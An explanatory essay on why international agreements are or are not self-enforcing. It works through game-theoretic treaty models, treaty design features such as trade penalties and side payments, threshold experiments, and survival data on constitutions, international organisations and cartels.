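A constitution applies to everyone in a country, including those who opposed it, but a treaty binds only the states that join. States also have no outside enforcer. One state can take another to the International Court of Justice. But nobody can make the accused state defend itself there or accept a punishment if it loses, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. International custom requires states to keep the treaties they have signed, but they are free not to sign.

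A state can take advantage of a treaty by staying out and enjoying what the members provide, or by joining and then breaking the rules. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, calls these the two types of free-riding and notes that most models deal with only one of them. The best-known results concern staying out.

### When membership is stable

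The usual test of membership comes from research on cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues studied a market where some firms form a cartel that sets the price and the others sell as much as they like at that price. All the firms gain from the cartel, but the outsiders gain more because they don't have to limit their output. Each firm therefore wants a cartel to exist but would often prefer to stay outside it.

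A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving it, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining it. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco applied this test to environmental treaties in the early 1990s, as did Barrett (1994) in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. Outsiders benefit from a pollution treaty much as they do from a cartel, because they get cleaner air without having to cut their own pollution.

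Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reduced the problem to a choice between making an effort and making none. Suppose there are ten identical states. Each unit of effort gives every state, including the provider, a benefit of 1 and costs the provider 2.6. Providing a unit therefore leaves a state 1.6 worse off, whatever the others do. Yet each state gets 7.4 (10 − 2.6) if all ten provide a unit and 0 if none does. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma with a defection pressure of 1.6.

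Each state first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then choose whatever is best for them as a group, and we assume for now that they all comply. Outsiders provide no effort. If *k* members provide effort, each member gets *k* − 2.6 and each outsider gets *k*. Two members would get −0.6 each, so they would agree to provide no effort. Three would get 0.4 each, so they would agree to provide it.

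The three-member treaty passes both checks:

- **Internal stability:** if one member leaves, the other two stop providing effort because it no longer pays. The state that left gets 0 instead of 0.4, so it does better by staying.
- **External stability:** an outsider gets 3. As a fourth member it would get only 1.4, so it stays out.

Any larger treaty fails the first check, because the remaining members would carry on after one left.

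| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member gets by leaving | An outsider gets by joining | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | An outsider joins |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 1.4 | Nobody moves |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | A member leaves |
| 7 | 4.4 | 7 | 6 | 5.4 | A member leaves |
| 10 | 7.4 | – | 9 | – | A member leaves |

The stable treaty produces a total gain of 22.2, which is 30% of the 74 that full cooperation would produce. The seven outsiders get 21 of the 22.2. Every state would rather be an outsider, and the model does not predict which three will join. Having no treaty is also stable, as Finus points out for models of this kind, because a state that signs alone changes nothing. In this example, three states would have to join together to start a treaty.

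Membership can also be low when countries choose how much effort to make. In the FAO study, Barrett modelled ten countries that each decide how much pollution to cut, with each further cut costing more than the last. The stable treaty again had three members, who each cut 120 units, while each outsider cut 40. If one member left, the other two would reduce their cuts to 80 each, which is just enough to deter it from leaving. The treaty achieved only about 12% of the possible gain from cooperation. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the number of countries in a stable treaty ranged from none to all, so three is not a general limit.

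### Large treaties and small gains

In the linear model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of a unit divided by the benefit it brings each state. Raising the cost therefore increases membership, but it also reduces what there is to gain:

| Cost of a unit | Stable number of members | Total gain if all ten cooperate | Total gain from the stable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
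| 1.6 | 2 | 84 | 16.8 |
| 2.6 | 3 | 74 | 22.2 |
| 5.6 | 6 | 44 | 26.4 |
| 8.6 | 9 | 14 | 12.6 |
| 9.6 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

A state stays in only if its departure would make the others stop their efforts. When the burden of effort is small relative to its benefits, a few members are enough to make the treaty worthwhile. A larger treaty would remain worthwhile if one member left, so every member would be tempted to leave. When the burden of a state's effort is almost as large as the benefit to all ten states together, the treaty is worthwhile only if all ten take part.

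Barrett concludes that many countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small. The table supports this, although a medium-sized treaty can still achieve more than a small one. The loss from incomplete cooperation grows steadily with the possible gains, from zero in the last row to 67.2 in the first.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, asked a lot, and nearly every country joined. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the last chapter of Barrett's study, argues that it may still not be a counterexample. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country did the same. With such incentives, much of the reduction in these chemicals might have happened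 without a treaty.

But that estimate covers one rich country. Poorer countries had less reason to act alone, and Barrett later credited the treaty's limits on trade with non-members for deterring free-riding. Those limits could also explain the wide membership, so the membership is weak evidence for his general result.

### What repetition changes

States deal with each other for years, so they could also punish a defector later. With the grim trigger, the ten states could sustain full cooperation at a discount factor as low as about 0.18, because a defector would gain 1.6 once and then lose 7.4 in every later period. But after a defection, all ten would prefer to resume cooperating rather than carry out the punishment.

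Barrett therefore requires the punishment to be renegotiation-proof. In his version, the offender does penance by providing effort for one period while the other nine provide none. Each of the nine then gets 1, but they would get 7.4 each by forgiving the offender at once. Among *N* states, the punishers are willing to go through with it only if

1 ≥ *N* − 2.6,

so full cooperation can last among at most three states. Greater patience does not help, because the problem is that punishing costs the punishers too much. In the two-party prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the victim profits from the penance.

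A milder punishment seems to avoid this, but Barrett rejects such schemes because some of the nine would rather forgive the offender. Suppose two of the nine stop providing effort for a period, while the offender and the other seven continue. The two punishers get 8 each instead of 7.4, so they don't want to cancel the punishment. The offender gets 5.4 instead of 7.4, and this loss of 2 next period offsets a gain of 1.6 now if the discount factor is at least 0.8. But the other seven also get only 5.4 each, so they would rather forgive. Sharing the punishers' gains wouldn't solve this, because the nine get 53.8 in total by punishing and 66.6 by forgiving.

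The limit of three therefore depends on how easily the others can make a new deal. If cancelling the punishment required everyone's consent, and states could not pay each other to give it, the two punishers could refuse, and ten patient states could cooperate fully. Farrell and Maskin's doubts about applying their definitions to larger groups are relevant to this limit.

Repetition can also support large groups when costs and benefits take a different form. In one case in the FAO study, the one-off model allows no stable treaty, while the repeated version can sustain full cooperation among as many as 67 countries. With other figures the limit rises to 102, but the gains are less than half as large. When there are more countries than the limit, the repeated model shows only that they cannot all cooperate fully, and doesn't predict what happens instead.

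### If one departure ends the treaty

The economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens (1994) reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities* by assuming instead that if some states left, the rest would stop cooperating and each pursue its own interest. They looked for agreements in the "core", meaning that no state or group of states could do better by breaking away.

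Under that assumption, all ten states in the example stay. A state that leaves alone gets 0 instead of 7.4, because the other nine stop providing effort. Groups also lose by leaving. Even nine states that left together and kept cooperating would get only 6.4 each, because the tenth would provide nothing. This result is stronger than internal stability, which considers only one departure at a time. Real states differ in how much reducing pollution costs them and how much they gain from it, so Chander and Tulkens add payments from the countries that suffer most from pollution to those that would otherwise lose by reducing it.

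The two sides disagree about how the remaining members would react. A state that leaves the full treaty gets 9 if the other nine continue and 0 if they stop. Barrett's assumption that they would continue seems more natural at first, because each of the nine would get 6.4 by continuing and nothing by stopping.

Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, replies that the remaining members should look further ahead. He gives an example with three countries, whose payoffs can be scaled to whole numbers:

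| What the three countries do | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All cooperate | 8 each |
| One leaves and the other two continue | 9 for the one that left, 3 for each of the others |
| None cooperates | 0 each |

After one country leaves, the other two can keep cooperating and get 3 each. If they stop cooperating, all three countries get 0 and have a reason to form the full coalition again. The two would accept 0 for a while to get 8 later, so a country that foresees this gains nothing by leaving. Chander argues that if countries can freely split up and merge, only the full coalition would form after such a collapse.

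This makes the threat possible, but it requires a lot of confidence in the recovery. The country that left would still get 9 if the other two gave in and cooperated without it, so it has a reason to wait. Each of the others could hope to be the one left out. In *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, Chander and Tulkens (2006) accept that the remaining states may be rational to continue cooperating when the departing state is unimportant, but think it would be irrational if that state was a major polluter or paid a large share of the costs. Their argument is therefore weakest where many small states share a problem.

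Finus objects that with such a strong punishment and suitable payments, the theory predicts full cooperation, so it is a poor guide to why global cooperation so often fails. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, is one test. When the United States refused to take part, Chander asked whether the other members would carry on or abandon the treaty. They carried on, and several won concessions on their original targets. This was closer to Barrett's assumption, even though the United States was a very large polluter.

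A smaller treaty came closer to the reaction that Chander and Tulkens describe. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (on behalf of Canada) banned the hunting of fur seals at sea, which had nearly wiped them out. According to FAO, if the parties could not agree on how to remedy a violation, any one of them could give notice and end the whole treaty nine months later. All four would then have lost from a return to uncontrolled hunting. But this threat was written into the treaty in advance, and there were only four parties, so the treaty's success is weak evidence about whether a large coalition would dissolve itself after one departure.

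### Joining and complying

Both theories assume that members keep their promises. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, call the usual term "self-enforcing" misleading because a treaty can have stable membership while its members cheat.

Barrett argued that once a treaty deters states from leaving, compliance comes "free of charge". The worst a member can do to the others is behave as if it had left, so a threat that prevents departures should also prevent cheating. McEvoy and Stranlund reply that this works only if members can monitor each other perfectly and at no cost. In the three-member treaty, a state that openly leaves gets 0 because the other two stop contributing. A state that stays and secretly contributes nothing gets 2 until the others find out, compared with 0.4 for complying, while the other two get −0.6 each.

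McEvoy and Stranlund cite hundreds of violations a year of the convention on trade in endangered species, and frequent seizures of chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol. Scholars disagree about how serious such cheating is. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties without formal sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because most treaties ask for little more than states would do anyway. If they are right, high compliance is poor evidence that states would comply with a demanding treaty.

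McEvoy and Stranlund suggest that members could pay an independent body to inspect them and fine those that cheat. In the ten-state example, suppose a payment of 1 buys one inspection and the largest possible fine is 2. Cheating saves a member 1.6, so deterring it takes at least an 80% chance of inspection, for which each member must pay 0.8. Members of a three-member treaty would then lose 0.4 each, but members of a four-member treaty would gain 0.6 each. The stable treaty therefore grows from three members to four, and the total gain rises from 22.2 to 26.4, with most of the increase going to the outsiders.

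When enforcement costs more, states need more partners to make joining worthwhile, so the resulting treaty can be larger. But if effort and inspection together cost each member more than 10, no treaty will form, because even with all ten states taking part, each would be worse off than without one. Inaccurate inspections raise the cost further. They cannot deter cheating at all if the chance of convicting an honest state and the chance of clearing a cheat add up to one or more.

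The model also assumes that a state will pay its fine. A state willing to cheat may instead refuse to pay or leave the treaty, and the inspectors have no more power to stop it than the International Court of Justice does. Inspections can reveal secret cheating, but the other members still need a punishment they are willing to carry out.

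## Treaty designs that make staying in worthwhile

A treaty can attract more members if its terms reduce what states get by staying out. In the ten-state example, a unit of effort costs its provider 2.6 and benefits every state by 1, and only a treaty of three was stable. Suppose each member can also impose a loss of 0.2 on each outsider at no cost to itself. With *k* members, an outsider then gets 0.8*k* instead of *k*, while members still get *k* − 2.6.

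| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member gets by leaving | An outsider gets by joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 7.4 | – | 7.2 | – |

The treaty of three is still stable, because an outsider that joined would lose 1.6 and avoid only 0.6 in penalties. But the treaty of ten is now stable too. A state that leaves it saves 1.6 but loses 1.8 in penalties from the other nine, and states that leave as a group do even worse.

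Outsiders start to join once there are eight members, when the penalties add up to 1.6. The ninth state breaks even by joining, and the tenth gains 0.2. With fewer than eight members, the penalty attracts no one and only lowers the total gain. In the three-member treaty, it reduces that gain from 22.2 to 18. With ten members, nobody has to impose the penalty, and the total gain is 74.

### Entry thresholds

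A clause that brings the treaty into force only when eight states have signed can select the larger outcome by changing what a state gets if it refuses to sign. If fewer than seven others sign, the treaty has no effect, so a state loses nothing by signing. If exactly seven others sign, it gets 5.4 by signing and 0 by refusing. If eight others sign, it gets 6.4 either way, and if all nine others sign, it gets 7.4 by signing and 7.2 by refusing. Signing therefore never leaves a state worse off than refusing, whatever it expects the others to do.

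Under the clause, seven willing states would do nothing if the eighth refused. They might not carry out this threat, since they could drop the clause, go ahead and get 4.4 each. A state that expected this would get 5.6 by refusing, only 0.2 more than by joining, whereas it would gain 1.6 if there were no penalty on outsiders. A threshold of ten would remove even the 0.2 gain, but it would let one stubborn state block the treaty.

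### Trade restrictions and climate clubs

The example assumes that imposing penalties costs members nothing. Most trade sanctions hurt both sides, so members may not want to impose them. A small tariff imposed by a large economy can be an exception, because foreign sellers often lower their prices to keep their customers and so pay part of the tax.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) used this effect to design a climate agreement. Members would put a minimum price on each ton of carbon dioxide, through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. One of his calculations assumes a carbon price of $25 and that all the other high-income countries have joined. If the club charged no tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside, but a 4% tariff would make it $44.1 billion a year better off inside.

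Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion a year that the United States would gain by taxing countries still outside the club. That gain would disappear if everyone joined. If the United States stayed out while every other region was a member, a 2% tariff would cost it about $10 billion a year, only a little more than the $8.2 billion it would save.

Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. He counted a club as stable only if no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together.

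| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions in the club |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |

At $100, most regions would rather pay the tariff than reduce their emissions so much. The club then has few members, so an outsider faces the tariff in only a few markets and has even less reason to join. Nordhaus also ran simulations with no tariff that started from the original membership of the Kyoto Protocol, and the coalition always collapsed.

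The model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. Suppose each outsider in the ten-state example imposed a loss of 0.2 on each member. The treaty of ten would still be stable, but outsiders would start to join at nine members instead of eight. Retaliation is most dangerous when a club is new and most states are still outside it. In a club of three, each member would lose 1.4 to the seven outsiders, more than the 0.4 it gains.

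Nordhaus accepts that his tariffs would conflict with current trade law. He proposes amendments that would permit them and forbid retaliation, but many of the targeted countries would have to agree to the amendments. He also warns that the damage to open trade could be serious. Some members would join only because the club had made staying out worse, as in Moe's account of trade blocs. South Africa and the Eurasia region lose in several simulations because their industries emit so much carbon, although Nordhaus finds that every region would prefer a club with a modest carbon price to no agreement.

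Iverson (2024) proposes a less demanding version with two tiers. Countries in the second tier avoid the tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. In his model, the United States and the European Union form the stable first tier, and emissions fall four and a half times as much as they would without coordination, but only a third as much as would be efficient.

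*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that linking trade to a shared problem produces a coordination game at best. Even when tariffs are credible, states still need assurance that others will join.

### Rewards and technical standards

Members can reward one another instead of penalising outsiders. If each member gave every other member a benefit of 0.2, outsiders would again start to join once there were eight members, but the treaty would leave no state worse off. Proposals to share AI's benefits with states that forgo frontier AI rely on the same incentive.

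A treaty can reward membership by excluding outsiders from a benefit, but members will carry out this threat only if they would lose something by sharing. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, discusses agreements to share research costs, which can give members' firms an advantage over their rivals. That advantage gives the firms a reason to keep the results from outsiders, but it may also make members reluctant to let everyone join. Threats to withdraw benefits that states already enjoy are less credible. Finus finds it hard to imagine states excluding a country from a trade agreement or a defence pact because it has not signed an environmental treaty.

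Rewards may be more useful at the start, when there are too few members for penalties to matter. In the model from *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, the best policy uses only rewards while cooperation is low and switches to punishment once cooperation reaches a set level.

A technical standard can reward members without anyone having to exclude outsiders if it becomes more valuable to each user as more countries adopt it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) cites MARPOL, a treaty that used equipment standards to limit the oil that tankers release into the sea. If many countries' ports accept only tankers that meet a standard, a shipowner who ignores it loses business. Early adopters still need to expect others to follow, and the technology that solves the problem must also be one that users gain from having in common.

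### Side payments

Members could also pay outsiders to join. In the original example, without penalties, a fourth state that joins the three-member treaty lowers its own payoff by 1.6 and raises each member's by 1, so the members could pay it the 1.6 and still gain. But each payer would then have about 0.87, and any one of them could get 3 by leaving, because the other three states would carry on without payments.

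Payments between members also give them something to fight over. Nordhaus imagines three regions that share a gain of 300 equally under majority rule. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and a majority can overturn any division in this way. Nordhaus therefore leaves such payments out of his club.

Payments between states are more useful when the states differ, as in Chander and Tulkens's scheme. The threat to stop paying is credible, since stopping saves the donor money. A recipient may still take the money and do nothing, or a donor may not pay after the recipient has done the work. Finus suggests paying in small amounts over a long period, so that neither side can gain much by cheating once. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a system of refunds that rewards members for reducing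 emissions and is meant to leave them no reason to exit.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-destroying chemicals, combined trade restrictions, payments and longer deadlines for poorer countries. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

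The treaty banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. An outsider could still make CFCs, but it lost the members' markets. The ban also stopped companies from moving production to a non-member and selling the chemicals back to members, as *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes.

Members had good reason to enforce the ban. Finus reports that American companies had developed substitutes and lobbied for trade sanctions because foreign competitors could offer only cheap CFCs. The restrictions covered only the chemicals that the treaty regulated, and negotiators created them together with the environmental rules, so nobody had to expel a country from an existing trade agreement.

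A fund paid developing countries little more than the extra costs of meeting their obligations, so most recipients roughly broke even. Finus considers the threat to suspend payments renegotiation-proof, because donors benefit from the suspension and recipients want to earn the money back. A developing country that failed to report its baseline data within a year could lose the funding and its exemptions. But a formal finding of non-compliance needed unanimity, and donors faced no comparable threat. Writing in 2004, Finus put the unpaid share of their contributions at 12–16% a year.

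Meanwhile, CFC substitutes became cheaper. The ten-state example shows why this could make the trade ban more effective. If the cost of a unit of effort falls from 2.6 to 1.6, joining costs an outsider only 0.6 before penalties. With a penalty of 0.2 per member, outsiders start to join at three members instead of eight. If the cost falls below 1, each state makes the effort even without a treaty.

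This makes it hard to tell how much the trade ban achieved. Finus also cites research suggesting that the cuts agreed in 1987 were close to what countries would have made anyway. Because nearly every country joined, members never had to show they would keep up the ban against a large group of outsiders for decades.

### Escape clauses

A treaty can attract every state and still lose members when circumstances change. In the ten-state treaty with penalties, a member gets 7.4 by staying and 7.2 by leaving. If that member's cost of effort rose from 2.6 to 2.9 for a year, it would do better to leave. If two states left, the other eight would each gain by leaving too, and the treaty could shrink back to three members.

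An escape clause lets a member suspend an obligation for a time without leaving. Suppose a state can skip a year's effort by paying a fee to the other members. In a normal year, skipping saves the state 1.6, so a fee above 1.6 stops it from using the clause routinely. The fee must be no more than 1.8, the penalty for leaving for the year. A fee of 1.7 meets both conditions. Nobody has to check whether the state's costs have risen, because the clause is not worth using in a normal year.

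The clause makes staying in more worthwhile during a bad year, because a state can pay a fee to skip its obligations instead of leaving. The other members lose the state's effort, but they receive the fee and keep a partner who will help to penalise outsiders. Without the fee, every member would skip every year. The state pays only because the others would otherwise treat it as an outsider, so the clause is no more credible than the threat to penalise outsiders.

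Under the Kyoto Protocol, a state that missed its target was punished by having to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. Finus saw two weaknesses in this rule. A new government could refuse to make up its predecessor's shortfall, and a state that kept missing its targets faced no harsher punishment. Many treaties, including arms control treaties, also let members withdraw after giving notice, which limits how severe any punishment can be.

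### Disaster as a penalty

Fear of a disaster could also keep states in an agreement. If pollution beyond a certain point would cause a catastrophe for everyone, each state has a reason to help prevent it. The catastrophe would itself be the punishment, so nobody would have to decide whether to impose one.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in their 2012 study with 400 students in Germany, who played once in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players announced a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

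When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, each player's equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who expected the others to buy their shares could save €6 by buying nothing, but would then lose €15 to the catastrophe. The players therefore faced a stag hunt, and 8 of 10 groups avoided the catastrophe. In another condition, the threshold was still known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all 10 groups avoided the catastrophe.

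Other groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, so to be safe they had to buy all 200. Near that total, another expensive chip costs €1. It pays its buyer €0.05 and makes the €15 loss one percentage point less likely, which is worth another €0.15. The chip is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer, as in a prisoner's dilemma. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold avoided the catastrophe. Sixteen bought so few chips that it was certain, and the other four bought few enough that it was at least 80% likely.

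Players' pledges were also less reliable when the threshold was uncertain. About four in five players bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged when the threshold was known.

The calculation also shows how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Each expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a range of *r* chips, buying one more reduces the expected loss by €15/*r*. That reduction is at least €0.95 only if *r* is below about 15.8. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared ranges above and below that value.

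| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that bought enough to be safe |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The sharp drop between the ranges of 10 and 20 chips fits the theory well. It also suggests that climate scientists would have to locate a tipping point very precisely before fear of crossing it was enough to make countries cooperate.

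States negotiate for years, however, and may learn more as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore had groups of six play for ten rounds. Some groups began with a very uncertain threshold and halfway through received a warning that narrowed the range. A warning that put the threshold within 10% of its expected value increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably, while one that put it within 30% did not help. Even so, Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none.

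## How long constitutions, treaties, international bodies and cartels have lasted

Historical records cover much longer periods than any experiment, and researchers have used them to count how many constitutions, international organisations and cartels have formed and ended. Most of these studies use survival analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients live. It estimates the hazard, meaning the chance that an arrangement ends in a given year if it has lasted until then, and identifies features that go with a higher or lower hazard. The method can include arrangements that still exist, even though their full lifespan is unknown.

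### Constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006, of which 192 were still in force. They estimated that constitutions last 17 years on average, that half end by age 18, and that 19% last to age 50. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Alberts and colleagues put the half-life of democratic constitutions at 16 years.

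Elkins and his colleagues based their explanation on Weingast's account of why rulers obey limits. A ruler who wants more power than the constitution allows can respect it, change it through an amendment or a favourable court ruling, or replace it. The ruler should be less likely to replace the constitution if other people would defend it, or if it is easy to change.

The data broadly supported this. Coups, internal crises and defeat in war shortened constitutions' lives. Constitutions lasted longer if courts could review whether laws complied with them, and public ratification helped in democracies but not in dictatorships. To measure flexibility, Elkins and colleagues estimated how often each constitution would be amended under average conditions, given its amendment rules. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared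 with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

Part of this gap comes from how they defined a constitution's death. They never counted a change made through the official amendment procedure as a death, however large it was. South Korea has rewritten its whole constitution this way several times, but such cases are unusual. Across 92 features of the texts, amended constitutions were almost identical to their earlier versions (a correlation of 0.98), while new constitutions differed much more from the ones they replaced (0.53).

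A more serious problem is that a constitution can last because rulers are able to loosen its limits on them. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their constitutions amended, rather than replaced, so that they could run for re-election. Mexico's constitution of 1917, by contrast, kept its limit of one presidential term. A constitution can also outlast the regime that wrote it, as Pinochet's 1980 constitution did in Chile. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, but Elkins and his colleagues describe its government as authoritarian throughout. How long a constitution lasts is therefore only a rough guide to whether rulers obey it.

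### International organisations

States founded 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them no longer existed by 2015. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average. Cooperation continued in some cases, since successors replaced 61 of them and another 40 merged with or joined other organisations.

Many international organisations ended during political upheavals. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations disappeared, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, also identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of their disappearance.

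Some organisations survived these shocks much better than others. European regional bodies were about seven times as likely to die as global ones. Technical and scientific organisations were the least likely to die, while security organisations were the most likely to die without a successor. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, survived both world wars. A country gains little by blocking mail under a postal agreement, but it may gain a military advantage by secretly breaking an arms agreement.

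Sixteen of the 47 international organisations that existed in 1914 ended during the First World War or the decade after it. The Rhine and Danube shipping commissions survived, partly because the war's winners changed who belonged to them. Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey lost their places on the Danube Commission, which shows that an organisation can adapt to a shift in power at some members' expense.

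Major international organisations die much less often than minor ones. *The Death of Major International Organizations* found only twenty-one deaths of major organisations since 1815. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) studied international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and found that about 52% were alive and functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and nearly 38% were "zombies" that continued to operate without making progress on their mandates. Organisations were more likely to stay active if their staff could make policy independently and they could attract talented people.

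A zombie international body can be self-enforcing but useless, so its survival should not be counted as success. Members have little reason to leave a body that requires nothing of them, and closing it takes effort.

### States that walk out

An organisation can also survive while losing members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, searched news reports and archives for departures from 534 organisations. They found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. About half of the states that withdrew later returned.

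States were more likely to leave an organisation if their policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, or if they were losing power relative to other members. The finding about losing power fits the earlier argument that a declining party has reason to act early. Populist and nationalist governments were not consistently more likely to leave, and organisations with strong enforcement did not lose more members.

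Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a last attempt to get an organisation to change. They estimate that states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. For example, the United States announced in 2018 that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, but stayed after negotiating lower costs for itself. Most organisations survive a departure, although losing a founding member makes them more likely to cease to exist.

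### Cartels

Cartels are a good test of self-enforcement because no court will enforce an illegal agreement to fix prices. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7.

Antitrust action ended nearly 80% of these cartels, sometimes after a member chose to expose the others. Under amnesty programmes, the first firm to confess can avoid punishment. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already under investigation for fixing vitamin prices, told the authorities about a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. That cartel was no longer raising prices much because Monsanto, a large producer, refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc didn't mention that it also belonged to a profitable cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members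 controlled the entire world market.

Levenstein and Suslow therefore separated cartels that the authorities broke up on their own from those that ended through a member's choice or outside competition. For the second group, three results bear on the theory:

- **Compensation:** about a third of the cartels had agreed how to compensate members that sold less than their quota, and these cartels were less likely to collapse. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that sold too much had to buy vitamins from the others at the end of the year.
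- **Punishment:** about 19% of the cartels had retaliated against a member, and these were more likely to collapse.
- **Patience:** cartels were more likely to collapse if a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. Such a firm needs money now and may not be around to enjoy future profits.

The result on punishment counts against the idea, found in Green and Porter's model, that price wars are a routine part of a healthy cartel. Successful cartels seem to prefer arrangements that correct small deviations before anyone has to retaliate. The result doesn't show that threats are useless, though. If a threat works perfectly, nobody has to carry it out, so punishment may be a sign that a cartel is already in trouble.

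Levenstein and Suslow counted a practice if it occurred at any time in a cartel's life. Cartels that last longer have more time to adopt a compensation scheme, which could make compensation look more helpful than it is. The same bias should make punishment look helpful too, so the opposite finding about punishment is more convincing.

Only six of the 81 cartels broke up mainly because of cheating. New competitors ended others. In the vitamin B6 market, Chinese producers outside the cartel raised their share from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, so the cartel's members could have lost their profits even if they had all kept to their agreement.

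Evidence on whether interest rates affect how long cartels last is mixed. Market rates made no difference to the international cartels, but *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's study of more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found more breakups when real interest rates were high. Both studies omit cartels that were never caught. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most estimates of the share of cartels that authorities uncover range from 10% to 33%.

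### What predicts survival

The lifespans are hard to compare because a cartel's collapse, a constitution's replacement and an organisation's merger are different kinds of events. Comparing the factors associated with lasting longer is more useful.

| What goes with a longer life | Evidence | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to adjust the terms | Constitutions that are easy to amend; cartels that compensate members | Staying becomes better than leaving after a shock |
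| Little to gain by defecting | Technical organisations | Members mainly need to coordinate |
| No sudden shift in power | Constitutions that avoid war and coups; organisations in peaceful decades | Old terms still match what each party could get by fighting or leaving |
| Members that can wait | Cartels without a nearly bankrupt member | Future cooperation outweighs a quick gain |
| Having already lasted a long time | Organisations after their first three decades; constitutions after about fifty years | People invest in the arrangement, but the weakest have also died already |

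Adjustable terms are the most interesting of these because designers can choose them. They appear to help both constitutions and cartels last, even though a constitution is public and governs millions of people, while a cartel is secret and may have two members. But the evidence is only a correlation, and parties who trust each other may find it easier both to agree on flexible terms and to stay together.

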